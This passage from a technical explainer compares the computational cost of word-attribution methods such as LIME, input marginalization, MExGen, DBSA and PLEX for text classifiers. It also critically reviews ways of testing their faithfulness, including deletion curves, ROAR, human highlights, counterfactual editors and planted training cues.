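| Replacement, threshold 0.00001 (791 candidates) | 19,800 | 237,000 | 25 / 300 |
| Replacement, full vocabulary | 763,000 | 9.2 million | 25 / 300 |

### Longer texts

LIME's count stays at 1,000 model calls however long the document is, so it gets 40 samples per word for a 25-word sentence but only about 3 per word for a 300-word document. Keeping 40 per word for the longer document would take 12,000 calls. LIME-LLM would have only 20 texts for all 300 words, and Mihaila and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explored how it scales to longer inputs.

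The replacement counts for 300 tokens are probably too high. Kim's team measured their averages on short film reviews, and fewer candidates should pass a given threshold in a longer text, because BERT's probability is concentrated on fewer words when it has more context. Its ten most likely candidates cover 81% of the probability in Pham's film reviews and 92% in the much longer reading-comprehension texts.

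A transformer also needs at least 12 times as much computation for each pass over 300 tokens as over 25, so leave-one-out takes about 140 times as much in total.

### Using fewer candidates

Kim's team compared the scores from shorter candidate lists with the scores from the full vocabulary:

| Candidates kept | Average number | Correlation with the full computation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.000001 | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
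| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| Top 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| Top 100 | 100 | 0.9823 |

They chose a threshold of 0.00001, but 0.001 seems a better choice for most purposes, as it needs 24 times fewer passes and the correlation hardly falls. A threshold that keeps 33 candidates on average also works better than always taking the top 100, because it uses few passes where BERT is nearly certain of the word and more where many words would fit.

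One word's score can have a large error even when the average correlation is high. If the omitted candidates have a total probability of 0.2, leaving them out can change the average output by up to 0.2. In the earlier example for "great", leaving out "no" lowers the score from 1.41 to 0, because "no" is the only candidate that changes the classifier's output.

Pham's team left out 19% of the probability on film reviews, which may be why their scores differed noticeably from those of the original procedure. They report, however, that both versions led to the same conclusions.

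Random sampling gives unlikely words a chance of being included. OLM draws 100 replacements per position, so a 25-token text needs at most 2,500 classifier passes. In practice it needs fewer, because a word drawn twice at the same position needs only one pass. The typical error is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by the square root of the number of draws. For "great", that is 0.28/√100, or about 0.03, compared with a score of 0.138 on the probability scale. With ten draws the error would be about 0.09, too large for a score this small.

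### From passes to seconds

A graphics processor can run many texts at once, so the number of passes is a poor guide to the waiting time. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, timed LIME and SHAP on BERT classifiers for emotion and depression:

| Average words | Altered texts | Texts per batch | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 | 16 | 5.67 |
| 10 | 512 | 32 | 6.34 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 64 | 7.13 |
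| 20 | 2,048 | 128 | 7.39 |
| 30 | 4,096 | 256 | 40.77 |
| 30 | 8,192 | 512 | 113 |

Every row has 16 batches, so 2,048 texts took only 30% longer than 256, even though the sentences were twice as long. Beyond 2,048 texts the time jumped, presumably because the batches were too large for the hardware to process at once. Rahulamathavan's team conclude that the computation LIME and SHAP need grows exponentially with sentence length, but their table can't show this, because they raised the number of altered texts along with the length. In LIME that number is a setting, and it doesn't have to increase with sentence length.

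LIME-LLM needs far fewer classifier passes but takes longer than these runs of up to 2,048 texts. Mihaila's team timed it on their 150 test texts in 2026:

| Generator | Calls | Total time | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 150 | 53 minutes | 21 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 58 minutes | 23 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150 | 2 hours 32 minutes | 61 seconds |
| LLiMe | 3,550 | 11 hours | 264 seconds |

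Asking for all 20 texts in one call clearly helps, but the number of calls doesn't explain the whole gap. LLiMe's calls took 11 seconds each to produce an average of 117 tokens, while Claude produced 1,806 tokens in 23 seconds. Gemini was the slowest of LIME-LLM's three generators, although it produced the least output. These times depend heavily on the service and might be quite different on another day.

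### Paying for each call

Batching saves time, but a paid interface still charges for every altered text. Suppose the classifier is a commercial language model that needs 200 tokens of instructions with each text. For a 25-token sentence, leave-one-out sends about 5,800 tokens, replacement with ten candidates per token about 56,000, and LIME with 1,000 samples about 212,000. LIME's texts are only half as long as the original, but this saves little because most of the tokens are instructions.

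Which method is cheaper therefore depends on the classifier. If it is a small BERT run locally, LIME-LLM's call to a large model is the main expense. If the classifier is a large commercial model, one such call may cost much less than the 980 classifier passes it saves.

### Sentences before words

Scoring every word of a long document also wastes model calls on stretches that don't affect the label. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) present MExGen, which scores whole sentences first and then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. They designed it for models that write summaries or answer questions, but it also works with the log-probability of a classifier's label.

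For a 300-word document with 15 sentences of 20 words each, leave-one-out on the sentences takes 16 passes. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into words takes 60 more, for a total of 76, compared with 301 for scoring every word from the start. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, uses ten altered texts for each unit it scores. It needs 150 passes for the sentences and 720 for the mixture of 60 words and 12 whole sentences, or 870 in total, compared with 3,000 for scoring every word from the start. C-LIME also changes at most three units at a time, so its altered texts stay much closer to the original than ordinary LIME's.

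The first round can rule out a sentence that matters. In "The acting is good but the plot is bad", "good" and "bad" each move the third invented classifier's log-odds by 2 points, but in opposite directions. Deleting the whole sentence therefore changes nothing, and the method never splits it. Two sentences that make the same point can also both score 0, for the same reason that "great" and "superb" did.

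The first round, which covers only whole sentences, is sometimes enough. When Monteiro Paes's team showed explanations of summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% preferred the version with finer detail and 44% preferred the version with sentences only, but the difference wasn't significant. The team also tried filling gaps with BERT and saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string, so someone with a small budget of model calls has little reason to start with BERT.

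The same approach can reduce the number of passes needed for replacement within a single sentence. Leave-one-out on 25 tokens takes 26 passes, and testing replacements above the 0.001 threshold for only the five highest-scoring words takes about 165 more. The total of about 191 is less than a quarter of the 825 needed to test every word, but this approach again misses redundant words.

### Models that return only sampled text

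Some language models return only text, and their answer to the same prompt can vary from one call to the next. Comparing one answer from before a change to the input with one from after it then shows very little, because any difference may be due to chance.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this by collecting many answers. Their method, DBSA, works as follows:

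1. Ask another language model for a few close alternatives to a word.
2. Collect 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to each altered prompt.
3. Convert the answers to embeddings, and measure how far apart the two sets are.
4. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a distance.

Testing k alternatives for each token in an n-token prompt takes 40 × (1 + nk) answers. With three alternatives per token, that is 3,040 answers for a 25-token prompt and about 36,000 for a 300-token prompt. The pseudocode collects new answers to the original prompt for every alternative, which nearly doubles those numbers.

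Even 40 answers per text may be too few. Suppose the first invented classifier returned only a label, choosing "positive" with its usual probability. Deleting "great" lowers that probability by 0.22, and with 40 answers per text the standard error of the difference is 0.09, so the effect would probably be detectable. Deleting "It" lowers the probability by 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to half of this smaller drop would take about 130 answers per text, or 650 for the original and its four shortened versions, compared with five passes if the classifier returned its probabilities.

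This is a problem for one of DBSA's own examples. None of the five highest-scoring words in a medical prompt had a statistically significant effect, and Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is stable. It could also mean that they had too few answers to detect an effect. They do show that the correlation between the word scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stabilizes as the number of answers grows, which is a sensible check before relying on the scores.

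### Explainers that pay in advance

Once trained, PLEX doesn't need altered texts. A small neural network processes two of the classifier's internal embeddings, one for a word and one for the whole text, and the word's score is the similarity between the two outputs. Rahulamathavan's team train the network to match LIME or SHAP scores on 400 sentences per label. Explaining a new text then takes one classifier pass, or about half a second for the BERT classifiers above.

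Computing the LIME scores used to train PLEX took about an hour for each task (three hours for SHAP), and the training took about six. If the same machine does everything, the seven hours of preparation save time overall after about 220 explanations that would otherwise take 113 seconds each, or about 3,700 that would take 7 seconds each. Each new classifier requires training a new PLEX. The method also needs the classifier's embeddings, so it can't explain a model that only accepts and returns text.

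The PLEX abstract reports more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but agreement on which words matter most is lower. In emotion classification, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, and their top three words overlapped by about 50%. The results closest to 92% are for sign, meaning whether a word counts for or against the label. For depression, PLEX and SHAP agreed on sign for over 75% of all words and for 91% of words with scores of at least 0.01.

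The training formula may explain part of this. It multiplies each word's error by the size of its LIME or SHAP score, so a word with a score of 0 adds nothing to the training loss, however wrong PLEX is about it. The network is therefore not directly trained to give irrelevant words a score of 0.

Agreement with LIME and SHAP is also an odd target, because both can be wrong. LIME gives "It" half a point in "It is great fun" because of the grammar rule, and a perfect copy of LIME would do the same. Training on thousands of words may average out LIME's random sampling errors, but it can't average out an error that LIME makes every time. This averaging could be why removing PLEX's top words sometimes hurt the classifier more than removing LIME's.

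## Judging which explanation is more faithful

Methods can give very different explanations of the same decision. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review that a BERT classifier had labelled. One gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the review, LIME and another gradient method gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to react to particular names wouldn't know which explanation to believe.

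A neural network's parameters don't contain a list of the words it relied on, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. They test for faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier used, and for plausibility, which is how well it matches the words that people think are relevant. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", an explanation highlighting "Posting" is faithful but implausible. An explanation highlighting "church" might seem plausible without reflecting what the classifier used.

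*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for a blank baseline. SHAP passes automatically, but its scores would still add up if they were shuffled among the words, so passing is only weak evidence that each word got the right score.

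### Removing the highest-scoring words

The most common tests remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and run the classifier again. A deletion curve works like this:

1. Rank the words by their scores for the label that the classifier chose.
2. Remove the top word and record the label's new probability.
3. Remove the next word as well, and continue until a fixed share of the text is gone.
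4. Plot the probabilities and measure the area under the curve, which is roughly their average.

A smaller area is better, since removing the words that mattered should make the probability fall quickly. For "It is great fun", deleting "great" and then "fun" lowers the first invented classifier's probability from 0.89 to 0.67 and then to 0.33. Deleting "It" instead lowers it to 0.80, and then deleting "is" doesn't change it.

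Comprehensiveness and sufficiency turn the same idea into two numbers:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top words alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency, despite the name. If the top words are "great" and "fun", comprehensiveness is 0.89 − 0.33 = 0.56 and sufficiency is 0.89 − 0.80 = 0.09. An explanation that picked "It" and "is" would have a comprehensiveness of 0.09 and a sufficiency of 0.56. The scores depend on how many words count as "top", so Hase and colleagues average them over four sizes, from 5% to 50% of the words, keeping the top words for sufficiency and removing them for comprehensiveness.

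Someone can score well on these tests without an explanation method, by trying random sets of words and keeping the set with the best score. When Hase's team gave this random search the same computing budget as LIME, typically 1,000 passes, it got better sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. LIME fared better on comprehensiveness. The scores also depended on how the classifier handled broken text. For classifiers trained on altered texts, the random search's comprehensiveness was up to 24 points lower, which suggests that some of the original score came from accidental reactions to unfamiliar input.

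A softer version of these tests keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favors methods with higher scores overall when measuring sufficiency. If one method scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another ranks them the same way but scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first keeps three words on average and the second keeps one. The first then gets a better sufficiency score just for leaving more text. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same share of words on average. With this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency for Llama and Mistral, two families of language models. The test still removes words by setting their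 embeddings to zero, though, and the choice of how to remove words matters a great deal.

### The winner depends on how the test removes words

Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization with a version of the deletion curve that replaces each word with one drawn from BERT's predictions, because deleting words would bring back the out-of-distribution problem the method was designed to avoid. They stopped after replacing 20% of the tokens, since BERT learned to fill gaps in mostly intact texts. On 700 film-review sentences, the area under the curve was 0.4972 for input marginalization, compared with 0.5170 for explanations that replaced words with the unknown-word token and 0.5284 for those that used the padding symbol. They concluded that their method measured word importance more accurately.

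They hadn't compared it with plain deletion. Pham and colleagues added that comparison and ran the test both ways, once deleting the words and once replacing them with BERT's top suggestion. They also repeated the film-review experiment with RoBERTa supplying the replacement words. Lower is better, and the best result in each row is in bold:

| Texts | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Padding symbol | Unknown-word token | Plain deletion |
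|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | **0.4241** |
| Film reviews | Replaces | **0.4922** | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | **0.2506** |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces | **0.2816** | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | Deletes | 0.4981 | 0.4524 | 0.4595 | **0.4416** |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | Replaces | **0.4798** | 0.5037 | 0.5087 | 0.4998 |

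Plain deletion ranks first in all three tests that delete words, and input marginalization ranks last in them. Input marginalization ranks first in every test that replaces words.

The first step of a deletion curve repeats the calculation that leave-one-out uses to rank words, so no other method can beat leave-one-out at that step. Input marginalization has the same advantage, on average, when the test draws replacements from the same language model. The advantage isn't guaranteed at later steps, where other words have already been deleted or replaced, but a curve that stops at 20% of a 20-token sentence has only four steps.

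A harsher version of the first invented classifier shows how the result can flip. Suppose it subtracts 3 instead of 1 when "It" or "is" has been deleted. Leave-one-out now ranks "It" and "is" first, with 3 points each, while input marginalization still ranks "great" first. Here is the probability of "positive" after removing each method's top word:

| How the test removes words | Leave-one-out removes "It" | Input marginalization removes "great" |
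|---|---|---|
| Deletes | **0.50** | 0.67 |
| Replaces | 0.89 | **0.75** |

Each method scores best on the test that changes the text the same way it does, and both tests describe the classifier correctly. The classifier reacts more to deleting "It" than to deleting "great", but more to replacing "great" with another adjective than to replacing "It" with another pronoun. The experiment can't determine which of these effects reflects a word's "true" importance.

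Pham's team argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle, which seems right, as both remove words in some particular way. The results from Pham's team undermine the conclusion Kim's team drew but don't show the opposite, since the results that favour plain deletion have the same weakness.

The margin for film reviews in the replacement test is also tiny. Input marginalization beat the padding symbol by 0.005, which is less than the 0.010 difference between two versions of input marginalization, one with the original probability threshold and one with only ten candidates. The gaps for sentence pairs are much larger.

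Neither team included a random ranking in these curves, so it's unclear how much better than chance any of the methods did. This can be a serious omission, since *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing tests of this kind for images are often poor at distinguishing real explanations from randomly generated ones.

Work on images has also confirmed that the choice of replacement affects the ranking of methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings from deletion tests, and from insertion tests that add features back, are highly sensitive to this choice. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the same two methods consistently did best in the deletion test, but which of them came first depended on what replaced the removed parts. The study used attention masking for its other experiments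 on the grounds that it was the most principled option. That is reasonable, but the choice still affects which method ranks first.

### Training a new classifier on what is left

LIME did better with BERT filling than without it in the retraining test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). ROAR removes the highest-scoring words from every training and test text and trains new classifiers on what is left, so no classifier has to process texts unlike those it was trained on. The lower the new classifiers' accuracy, the better the explanation.

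Pham and colleagues trained five classifiers for each condition on film reviews. They ran ROAR once with deletion and once with BERT filling the gaps:

| Test | Removed | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | Random words | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes | 10% | 74.59 | 76.22 | 89.22 | 0.037 |
| Deletes | 20% | 68.94 | 70.07 | 87.75 | 0.174 |
| Deletes | 30% | 67.89 | 66.54 | 85.62 | 0.197 |
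| Replaces | 10% | 76.79 | 77.36 | 89.38 | 0.267 |
| Replaces | 20% | 71.95 | 71.56 | 88.23 | 0.631 |
| Replaces | 30% | 67.62 | 67.68 | 85.21 | 0.925 |

The p-values compare leave-one-out with input marginalization. Only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it favours leave-one-out. With six independent comparisons, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if the methods were equally good, so this is weak evidence that leave-one-out is better. The random column gives stronger evidence that both methods find words that carry information about the label, since both beat random words by 12 points or more.

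An explanation should reveal which words the classifier uses, and these may not be all the words that carry information about the label. ROAR judges the explanation of one classifier by the accuracy of another. Suppose every positive review contains both "great" and "superb", but the original classifier learned to use only "great". A faithful explanation highlights only "great". When that word is removed, the new classifier learns to use "superb" instead, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the faithful explanation scores badly. An explanation that wrongly highlighted both words would score better.

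Deleting words can also reveal the label. Removing the words that an explanation counts towards a positive label may leave "but" and "dull" behind, so the new classifier could learn that leftover criticism means a positive review. This may be why accuracy rose when the same team deleted more of the words that ordinary LIME ranked highest.

Hase and colleagues add that ROAR only evaluates large sets of explanations at once, so it can't show whether the explanation of one particular decision is right. They make a similar objection to EVAL-X, which uses a separate model trained to grade explanations, because the grades may not reflect how faithful the explanations are to the original classifier. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, and the results in the table required training 30 new classifiers for each method.

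### Comparing explanations with human highlights

Another test checks how well the highest-scoring words match the words that people marked as the reason for a label. Pham's team set negative scores to 0, highlighted every word above a threshold, and chose the threshold that worked best for each method. Precision is the share of highlighted words that people had also marked, recall is the share of the marked words that the method highlighted, and F1 combines the two:

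| Texts | Measure | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Precision | 0.476 | 0.513 |
| Film reviews | Recall | 0.608 | 0.525 |
| Film reviews | F1 | 0.534 | 0.519 |
| Sentence pairs, marked by at least two people | F1 | 0.544 | 0.524 |
| Sentence pairs, marked by three people | F1 | 0.521 | 0.457 |
| Reading comprehension | F1 | 0.232 | 0.093 |

Leave-one-out has the higher F1 throughout, although input marginalization is more precise on film reviews. The difference comes partly from how much each method highlights. On film reviews, leave-one-out highlighted 40% of the tokens and input marginalization 30%, while people marked 37%. On reading comprehension, leave-one-out highlighted 27% and input marginalization 6%, while people marked 16%. People marked whole sentences in the reading comprehension task, so a method that picks out only one or two decisive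 words in a sentence will have poor recall.

The film-review result looks even less impressive when compared with simply highlighting every word, which would give a precision of about 0.37 and a recall of 1. The resulting F1 of about 0.54 is slightly better than that of both methods. On reading comprehension, highlighting everything would give an F1 of about 0.28, also better than both. The results for sentence pairs are more informative, because highlighting everything would give only about 0.31 and 0.17 there.

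The bigger problem is that this test measures plausibility. Pham's team justify it by saying that a classifier that predicts people's labels well should rely on the words people consider important. But the newsgroup classifier predicted its labels well and still relied on "Posting". An explanation that reveals reliance on such an odd word would score badly on this test, as it would against the sentiment tags Kim's team used.

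Pham and colleagues also randomised the classifier's last layer, and the results again counted against input marginalization, though not very clearly. Their cautious claim that there is no evidence that input marginalization is better than leave-one-out is well supported, but their results don't establish that it is worse. They tested only versions of BERT on three datasets, and used only film reviews for the retraining tests. The replacement words came from BERT's base model, which is small and old by now. A stronger language model would probably suggest more natural words, but it would also guess the original word more often, so more of the words that matter could get scores near 0.

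### Asking an editor to flip the label

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to design a test with only fluent text. If an explanation has found the words that matter, they argue, rewriting just a few of them should be enough to change the label. The test uses a second language model, the editor, and works as follows:

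1. Hide the top 10% of the words.
2. Give the editor the remaining text and the classifier's second choice of label, and have it fill the gaps.
3. Run the classifier on the new text.
4. If the label hasn't changed, hide another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The explanation's grade is the average share of words hidden when the test stops, so lower is better. The classifier was Gemma-2b, a small language model, in two versions. One had further training on each classification task, and the other was a general version trained to follow instructions. The editors were two sizes of Pythia and GPT-J, all trained to fill gaps in a way that fits a given label. These are the results with the smallest editor, averaged over 200 texts:

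| Method | Film-review sentences, trained on the task | Film-review sentences, general model | News topics, general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Erasing one token | 35.5 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| Random words | 44.6 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients barely differ from the random baseline in the first column, and on news topics with the general model, no method consistently beat random words. Simple methods, such as erasing one token at a time, did better on film reviews. A failed search counts as 50, so averages in the mid-40s mean that the editor often couldn't change the label.

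Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also checked whether the altered texts were out-of-distribution, which they defined as the classifier giving a text a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. With the general model, at least 93% of the texts that had mask or unknown-word tokens in place of the top words were out-of-distribution, compared with only 1% to 11% of the edited texts. With the task-trained model, the figure was under 3% for every kind of alteration. They take this as a sign that task training makes a model more resilient to damaged input. But they also cite research showing that such training weakens the general knowledge of language needed to detect unusual text, so the low figure may only mean that the task-trained model is worse at detecting it.

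Their other argument is that the three editors produced consistent rankings of the methods, while the cruder ways of removing words produced different rankings for the general model. The editors' agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because all three had the same kind of training and fill gaps in the same way, and three deletion tests would probably agree with each other too.

The test is therefore open to the same circularity as the one by Kim's team. It removes words by replacing them with generated text, so it should favour explanations that do the same. This bias could not have appeared in the results, because none of the methods tested used a language model to replace words. The grade also depends partly on where the editor can insert a decisive word. If "is" is hidden in "It is great fun", the editor can write "isn't", which would change the label for many sentiment classifiers.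 "Is" would then look important even though it had nothing to do with the positive label. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk that the editor might exploit the classifier's own shortcuts to flip the label.

### Planting a cue

The only way to get an answer key for a real neural network is to control what it learns. Bastings and colleagues did this by planting cues in the training data:

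1. Invent two tokens that appear nowhere in the dataset, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Copy some real texts, insert one of the tokens at a random position, and set the label to match it, whatever the text says.
3. Add these copies to the original data, making it 20% larger, and train a classifier on the mixture.
4. Check that the classifier follows the cue on new texts, and that a classifier trained without the copies doesn't.
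5. Explain the first classifier's decisions on texts with the cue, and see whether the cue comes out on top.

The check in step 4 makes this convincing because it implies that the cue determined the label. Classifiers trained on the mixture labelled at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing.

The team also planted two harder cues. In one, the token determines the label only if a second token is also present. In the other, both "#0" and "#1" are present and their order determines the label. Real data contains similar cues. For example, classifiers trained on long film reviews have learned to rely mostly on a rating like "3 out of 10" when the review contains one, and the "3" means nothing by itself.

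They tested LIME with three ways of removing words, along with several gradient methods. Here is the share of the cue's tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT, averaged over two film-review datasets and one of toxic comments. LIME used 3,000 samples per text:

| Method | One token | Two tokens together | Two tokens in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
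| LIME, mask token | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

LIME nearly always finds the token when a rule depends on only one, but it often misses one of the two when a rule needs a pair. On the long film reviews, with the unknown-word token, readers would have had to go down to about the 97th word in LIME's ranking, on average, to find both. Anyone who read only the top ten words would have missed part of the rule.

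On average, deletion did worse than the unknown-word token, but it did slightly better for all three cues on the long reviews and about equally well for an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Bastings's team suggest that the unknown-word token works better than the mask token because it appears in the classifier's training on the task. All the results come from a single run, so the small differences may not mean much.

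The gradient norm did very well for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of most two-token cues. Gradient × input found every single-token cue in the LSTM but under half of them in BERT. A method that passes on one type of classifier therefore needs testing again on another.

These tests didn't include leave-one-out or input marginalization, and both would need slightly different cues. If a planted "#1" means "positive" and the rest of the review is also positive, the cue is redundant, so leave-one-out could give it a score near 0. Using only texts that contradict the cue avoids this. Bastings's team built such a test set as a check, and the methods they tried got similar results on it.

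Invented tokens are too easy a test for input marginalization because BERT can't predict a token that was absent from its training data. The test would therefore never reveal the method's main weakness, which is that it gives low scores to predictable words. A fair test would also plant a cue that BERT can predict from context, such as the last word of a stock phrase.

### A fairer comparison

Someone comparing a deletion method with a replacement method can avoid most of these problems with the following protocol:

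1. **Test with both operations.** Draw two curves for each method, one that deletes the top words and one that replaces them. Take the replacement words from a different language model from the one that the explanation used. This reduces the shared advantage but doesn't remove it.
2. **Include a random baseline.** Remove the same number of randomly chosen words, and repeat this several times for each text. When comparing explanations with human highlights, also report the result of highlighting every word.
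3. **Plant a cue in a copy of the training data.** Use some cues that a language model can predict and some that it can't, and put them in texts that point to the opposite label.
4. **Estimate the uncertainty from the texts.** Recalculate each difference on many random resamples of the test texts. Training the same classifier five times shows only how much the training varies.
5. **Report each result separately.** Keep human agreement in its own column, labelled as plausibility.

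A method has a real advantage if it beats both its rival and the random baseline whether the test deletes words or replaces them. If each method wins only on the test that changes the text the way it does, the curves don't show which is more faithful.

Averaging the two curves wouldn't settle the question either. In the results from Pham and colleagues, plain deletion would have the better average on film reviews, 0.465 against 0.483 for input marginalization, but only because it is better by 0.049 on the deletion test and worse by 0.014 on the replacement test. Deleting words may move this classifier's probabilities more than replacing them does, in which case the average would mostly reflect the deletion test.
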